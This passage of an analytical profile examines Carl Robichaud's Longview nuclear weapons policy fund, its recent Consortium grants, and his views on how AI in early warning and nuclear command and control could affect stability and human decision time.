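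Longview doesn't give the fund's current size, so it's hard to say how far the fund has recovered. Donors also have little outside evaluation to go on and must rely largely on Longview's own judgement. Under the earlier rules of Giving What We Can, a group that helps people choose where to donate, the fund would have qualified for a recommendation because Longview manages it. The group now recommends only funds whose managers it has examined, and it hasn't yet examined Longview's nuclear work, so the lack of a recommendation isn't a criticism of the fund.

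### Paying for people and ideas in advance

In 2021 Robichaud likened his "modest and patient" approach to that of AI safety donors, who were funding researchers even though nobody knew what the solution would look like. He described the task as seeding a field.

The comparison works as a defence of spending under uncertainty, but the two fields were at different stages. AI safety was young and most of its institutions were new, while nuclear policy already had 70 years of theory, established think tanks and many senior experts. In the same session, Rohlfing said the nuclear field's problem was that young people were leaving because they saw no career ladder. A fellowship does little good if the fellow can't find a job afterwards, so the field needs steady salaries at least as much as seed money.

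The fund's current strategy has three parts, according to Longview Philanthropy. It pays for applied research, so that officials have a detailed proposal ready when they are prepared to act. It supports Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues, which maintain some contact when governments have stopped talking. It also trains technical experts for government jobs. Robichaud admits that the dialogues are hard to evaluate, partly because their ground rules are so secretive.

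The fund focuses on how new military technology, including AI, space systems and missile defence, affects deterrence, and on how to manage competition between the major powers now that New START has expired. It also considers work on ending a nuclear conflict, on relations between NATO and Russia, and on how well civilisation could withstand a war.

In 2022, Robichaud also wanted to change how society sees nuclear weapons, through treaties, laws and culture, and to strengthen the norm against using them. Changing public attitudes is not among the fund's three current methods. If low awareness and low funding reinforce each other, a strategy aimed at officials and experts does little to break that cycle. Toma instead wanted donors to pay for lobbying, political campaigns and professional public relations. Robichaud's choice is easy to defend on a small budget, since a few hundred thousand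 dollars can support a serious research project but would add little to a national campaign. His grantees may, however, have good proposals ready for politicians who feel no pressure to adopt them.

### The Consortium's first round

Longview now makes many of its grants alongside other funders. In April 2025, Carnegie, by then the largest private funder in the field, announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. Robichaud said the group was bringing in a new wave of philanthropists. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation has since joined.

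The pledge replaces only part of what MacArthur used to give. If the full pledge is spread over two years, it comes to about $5 million a year, a third of MacArthur's average in Toma's data. Some of it isn't new money, because Carnegie was already funding this work. Carnegie also announced its own grants to 20 organisations in January 2026 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

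The Consortium announced its first awards on the same day. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the Consortium chose 12 of nearly 500 applications and awarded them a total of $5.44 million. That is about 2.4 percent of the applications, with an average award of about $453,000. Longview helped fund ten of the projects, which received $4.55 million in total, but Carnegie doesn't say how much each funder gave.

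These awards are also the best public guide to Longview's recent funding. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether inspectors could verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The Council on Strategic Risks, Longview's first grantee, received $487,000 for a dialogue on strengthening the treaty, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute received $275,000 to model nuclear escalation in orbit. These three grants made up a quarter of the money awarded. In 2022 Robichaud thought countries were unlikely to station nuclear weapons in space while the treaty held, though he wanted more research on Chinese systems that might pass through orbit. The shift toward funding work on space makes sense because American officials have since warned that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites.

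Other grants went to an independent estimate of China's nuclear programme ($473,500), a model of the effects of nuclear war ($491,000) and a project on whether deterrence can be restored after it fails ($650,000). None of the 12 titles describes a training programme, although the call had invited such programmes and talent is one of Longview's three priorities. Carnegie's separate grants include a programme for new nuclear security professionals.

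The Consortium's awards covered only about 8 percent of the $68 million in promising proposals. This strongly suggests a funding gap, but the figure may overstate its size. Applicants could ask for up to $750,000 over two years and could enter with only a 1,000-word concept note and a short form, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025). The Consortium welcomed several entries from the same organisation and didn't require experience in nuclear policy. Presumably, some applicants had asked other funders for the same money, and some could have managed with part of it.

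The size of the $68 million figure is also suspicious. Spread over two years, it comes to $34 million a year, about as much as the whole field was probably receiving after MacArthur left. If the promising proposals were about as large as the winning ones, there were roughly 150 of them, and it would be surprising if all of them were nearly as good as the top 12. The funders also have an interest in showing that good work is going unfunded, because they are trying to attract more donors. The figure does show that many people want to do this work and that the Consortium has plenty of proposals to choose from. To show how much another dollar would achieve, the funders would have to say how the best rejected proposals compared with the weakest winners.

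Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), which opened in April 2026, asked more of applicants than the first call. They had to name the people they hoped to influence and explain how this would lower the risk. General training without a defined route to lower risk was unlikely to win funding, and public awareness campaigns without a clear path to decision-makers were not a priority. These terms are stricter than Robichaud's language about seeding a field, and a little closer to the line of sight that MacArthur's evaluators had looked for. But applicants only had to show a plausible route, and didn't have to promise a result by a fixed date.

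The largest grants can now reach $1 million over three years, which should give researchers somewhat steadier work. The Consortium expected to announce its decisions in late autumn or winter, and no awards were public by early December 2026.

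## How does he think AI could affect nuclear command, control and stability?

Robichaud expects AI to become part of the systems that warn leaders of a nuclear attack and help them decide how to respond. He thinks this could make warnings more reliable if governments do it well, but he worries that they won't. His public remarks on AI are limited to a few passages in talks and podcasts and a quotation in a press release, so most of the detailed argument comes from other people, including some he funds.

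### What he said between 2014 and 2021

In 2014, before AI was the obvious example, he told Open Philanthropy that new technologies could upset deterrence in the same way as missile defence. He listed cyberweapons, hypersonic missiles, space weapons, automated weapons and engineered bioweapons. Automated weapons don't necessarily involve AI in today's sense, and he didn't mention using machines to give warnings or make launch decisions. He wanted independent researchers to study how these technologies would interact. Carnegie was already funding a little of this work. It put out a call for proposals in late 2014 and planned to fund the first of them in autumn 2015.

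In his 2020 EA Global talk, Robichaud said that as militaries adopted AI for everything else, it was only a matter of time before the technology reached early warning and decision-making. He also thought some governments might be tempted to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons.

Automating retaliation is tempting because a leader might decide against it. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliation can't save anyone, and an enemy who suspects the leader would hold back may doubt the threat. A machine that launches whenever an enemy crosses certain red lines removes the leader's choice, which makes the threat very believable, provided the enemy knows about the machine. But nobody can call off the launch if the machine has misread the situation. Robichaud called this "a terrifying prospect" because AI systems were unreliable and hard to explain, and an adversary might interfere with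 them.

On stage with Rohlfing in London in 2021, he said that command systems were becoming more digital and complex, and that war was speeding up "as we automate things". He added that faster, more accurate weapons were leaving leaders less time to decide. He didn't name AI as a cause, but Rohlfing listed it among several increasingly entangled areas that commanders have to manage. She was also hopeful that AI could help inspectors detect secret weapons programmes.

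### Early warning and the president's 18 minutes

Robichaud discussed AI in early warning most fully on the Hear This Idea podcast in 2022. He said that AI was already entering the systems that interpret satellite and radar signals, and would make them more reliable if governments integrated it well. He worried that people can't easily see how an AI system reaches a conclusion, and that it works less well when it has little training data.

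Data is unusually scarce here because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Developers have to rely on tests, simulations and peacetime data, and the enormous improvement in AI since 2022 hasn't changed that. A system could learn a pattern that works in every exercise but fails in a war. His host told an old and possibly exaggerated story about a neural network that researchers had trained to find tanks in photographs, but that had learned to tell cloudy days from clear ones. Robichaud replied that such mistakes are fine when people can test a system and correct its flaws, but that a single failure in nuclear warning could be catastrophic.

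He also called AI "seductive". He expected militaries to come to see it as ordinary software, and thought it would enter nuclear command and control even if people tried to prevent it.

Better accuracy might even add to the danger, because people would be more inclined to believe an alarm. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a real attack is 0.5 percent a year, and the warning system always detects one but also gives a false alarm every 20 years on average. Only about one alarm in 11 would be real, and a sensible president would hesitate. If AI cut false alarms to one every 200 years, half of all alarms would be real. If the president's chance of retaliating against a false alarm then rose from 2 percent to 50 percent, the risk of an accidental war would rise from 0.1 percent a year to 0.25 percent. A president who stayed just as cautious would be much safer with the better system.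 But distrust of a warning system mattered in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a warning of five American missiles partly because he knew the system was prone to error, as Robichaud recounted on Clearer Thinking.

The other difficulty is time. In 2020 Robichaud said that an American president would be lucky to have 18 minutes to decide after the first detection of a launch. That estimate describes the existing system, without AI. Faster analysis could leave the president more of that time, but it could also lead each side to expect quicker decisions from the other. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that AI could force dangerously short response times and encourage arms races and riskier nuclear postures. A government prepared to respond later, as Robichaud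 recommends, would have time to check its AI systems' output.

### Finding weapons and breaking into networks

AI could also threaten a country's second-strike capability. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly by hiding. Satellites and other sensors collect more data than human analysts can study, but AI could search it for missile launchers and pass on their locations before they moved. Accurate missiles, some non-nuclear, could then destroy the launchers. On Hear This Idea, Robichaud said a country whose arsenal is under threat will build more weapons, let more people launch them or shorten its decision process. Any of these would make a crisis more dangerous.

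He said in 2020 that China and North Korea already feared such a strike, but he attributed this to the digital revolution in general and treated AI as a separate problem. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Herbert Lin, 2025) makes the connection explicitly. It lists an adversary's use of AI against the survivability of nuclear forces as a research topic, along with interference in command systems and disinformation aimed at leaders. The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund's current priorities also include AI-enabled targeting, according to Longview Philanthropy. Robichaud manages the fund and presumably agrees, though he hasn't publicly made the argument in his own words.

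A successful disarming strike would still be extremely hard. If a country had 100 hidden launchers and an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, about five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 percent. These figures assume that the attacker's failures are independent, so a breakthrough that exposed every launcher at once would be far more threatening. Robichaud considers American submarines essentially undetectable, which makes the danger smaller for the United States than for China or North Korea. But fear of a disarming strike can do damage even if no country is able to carry one out, because, as he pointed out in 2022, nuclear planners who don't prepare for the worst case don't keep their jobs for long.

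His remarks on cyberattacks are more detailed, but they are mostly about older problems. He said that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had concluded in 2013 that attackers could get into any American weapon system, including nuclear ones. Replacing equipment from the 1960s and 1970s with modern computers can create new weaknesses. Keeping a system off the internet helps, but technicians still have to service it and someone has to supply the chips. An intruder could hide a real attack, fake one, or make leaders doubt what they were seeing. AI would give intruders something else to tamper with, a risk Robichaud raised in 2020. He hasn't said much about AI making cyberattacks more effective.

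Robichaud says AI could help more countries build a bomb. In 2022 he named fissile material and technical expertise as the main bottlenecks, and said that scientists with AI support might need only a smaller, less skilled team and be able to keep the work more secret. On Clearer Thinking in 2024 he said that the Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people and $2 billion, and that a much smaller group could match its output today. He gave AI as one of several reasons, but added that better surveillance was making secret programmes easier to find. The claim that AI could help seems right for countries that already have a nuclear industry. A terrorist group would still need the uranium or plutonium, and Robichaud thought that a small group bent on mass harm might find biotechnology cheaper.

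### What Longview is paying for

The clearest public example of Longview's funding in this area is its support for a study of AI in NC3 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In the institute's announcement, *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024), Robichaud said everyone had heard "the familiar appeals for more research and confidence-building", and that he liked the institute's focus on "concrete and actionable steps forward". His statement there appears to be his latest published comment on AI. Gentzel, his co-manager, wanted the project to use wargames, among other methods, to identify particular uses of AI that would strengthen or weaken command and control.

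The Institute for Security and Technology had worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on AI and international stability in 2018, and had also proposed confidence-building measures with State Department support, according to its paper *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

The first phase led to a workshop in April 2025 for people from policy, the military and the technology industry. The Institute for Security and Technology published its three main conclusions in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025): strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions; specialists urgently need wargames that test AI decision aids under stress; and no existing framework credibly covers how to certify and verify AI in military systems, let alone in NC3.

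These are the institute's conclusions, and Robichaud hasn't publicly endorsed each of them. They are sensible, but they mostly describe work that somebody still has to do. The institute also said there was a lack of deep analysis of what AI in NC3 would mean for deterrence. Robichaud backed the project because it would go beyond appeals for more research, so this is a slightly awkward first result. But a useful standard is hard to write without knowing how militaries intend to use the technology, and they keep much of that secret.

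Longview then paid for a second phase, which the institute announced in December 2025. Four working groups are studying competition between countries, views from other nuclear-armed states, technical developments, and norms. By June 2026, they and the executive committee had held half their planned meetings, including one in Washington with 83 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026). The institute planned to deliver final recommendations to senior officials and AI leaders by late 2026.

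The executive committee is an unusual mix that includes Bob Kehler, a retired general who once commanded American nuclear forces, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Such a group may find it hard to agree on much, but officials would have good reason to listen if it did. Gentzel belongs to the working group on competition, which gives Longview a close view of the work but also means the funder will be judging a project its own staff helped carry out.

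### Would a government let AI decide?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* mainly argues that political leaders would never let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or blindly follow its advice against their own judgment. Any such plan would also cause a public outcry and require changes to an enormously expensive command system.

The Soviet Union's experience partly supports this. In the 1980s, its planners considered and rejected a fully automatic retaliation system. But they built Perimeter, which could allow a few officers in a bunker to launch the surviving missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. The Soviet government feared losing its leaders in a first strike and was willing to delegate a great deal, though it kept people in the process. David Hoffman tells this story in *The Dead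 Hand*, a book Robichaud recommends.

This makes a fully automatic launch system look unlikely, but possible. The argument is much weaker against Robichaud's concern about early warning. A president can keep complete authority over the weapons and still start a war because of a false warning that AI helped to produce. Presidents' confidence in their own judgment offers little protection when all their information comes from the same system and they have only minutes to check it.

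The best-known international commitment has the same gap. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's summary mentioned only that decision, but Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, described the commitment more broadly, as agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. Shanahan is a retired American general who now sits on the executive committee of the project Longview funds.

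The statement is not a treaty. It doesn't provide for inspections, define human control, or commit any other nuclear-armed state, including Russia. Both countries remain free to use AI for early warning, intelligence, targeting and advice to leaders. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, presents the agreement as only a starting point.

The United States also has few detailed rules on AI in NC3. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress endorsed a similar principle in its defence law for 2025. But neither specifies how often a warning system may be wrong or which parts of NC3 should do without AI. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists found that no US government guidance constrained the integration of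 AI into NC3. Given the earlier commitments, that was too strong if taken literally, but it still seems to hold for public guidance on these practical questions. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable saw significant room for new policy on AI in NC3, according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). In June the Institute for Security and Technology said there was still no shared international framework.

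Few people in this debate want to keep AI out altogether. Participants in the same roundtable also discussed how AI could reduce nuclear risks. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Marion Messmer (2025) warned about AI in nuclear decisions but also suggested that carefully controlled AI could help prevent a nuclear conflict. In the *Texas National Security Review*, Lin (2025) saw possible benefits in planning, predictive maintenance, and keeping weapons safe and secure. These are easier cases than early warning because engineers usually have time to catch a bad maintenance prediction.

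Lin wants meaningful human control over nuclear decisions and argues that governments should judge AI's risks in the context of a country's whole nuclear posture. This fits Robichaud's views on time pressure, since a faulty warning is much more dangerous in a country that plans to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. Lin doubts that countries could easily verify an agreement to restrict AI, and recommends that they also set their own limits.

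Robichaud holds a similar view and also thinks AI could improve early warning. Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about whether militaries can test these systems well enough before depending on them. Robichaud has also suggested improvements that don't need AI. The United States could spend more on designing its early warning system for reliability, and a large number of small, cheap satellites could still provide warning if some failed.

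### What he takes from the Baruch Plan

On Hear This Idea, Robichaud also discussed the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. He said it wasn't his area of expertise, but he thought the plan was probably doomed because the Soviet Union didn't believe the United States would give up its weapons, and the Americans didn't believe the Soviets would refrain from building their own. Neither side had a good way to check. He wondered whether the plan might have had a better chance in an age of satellites and modern monitoring, especially since there were so few nuclear facilities at the time and no civilian nuclear power.

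Robichaud's main lesson was that it is much easier not to start something than to stop after spending money and political capital on it. He agreed with his host that this applies beyond nuclear weapons, and said countries should be careful about adopting risky new technologies. He didn't propose a Baruch Plan for AI, and warned that the nuclear age is a poor model for controlling engineered pathogens.

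The Biden-Xi statement follows this principle, because both countries renounced something that neither was known to be doing. According to AI Frontiers, that is also why it was so easy to agree. For early warning, the best time for restraint may already have passed, since Robichaud believed in 2022 that AI was entering these systems and that nobody could keep it out. Modern monitoring may not help much, because a satellite can photograph a missile field but can't show whether the officers in a warning centre are relying on AI to interpret their screens.
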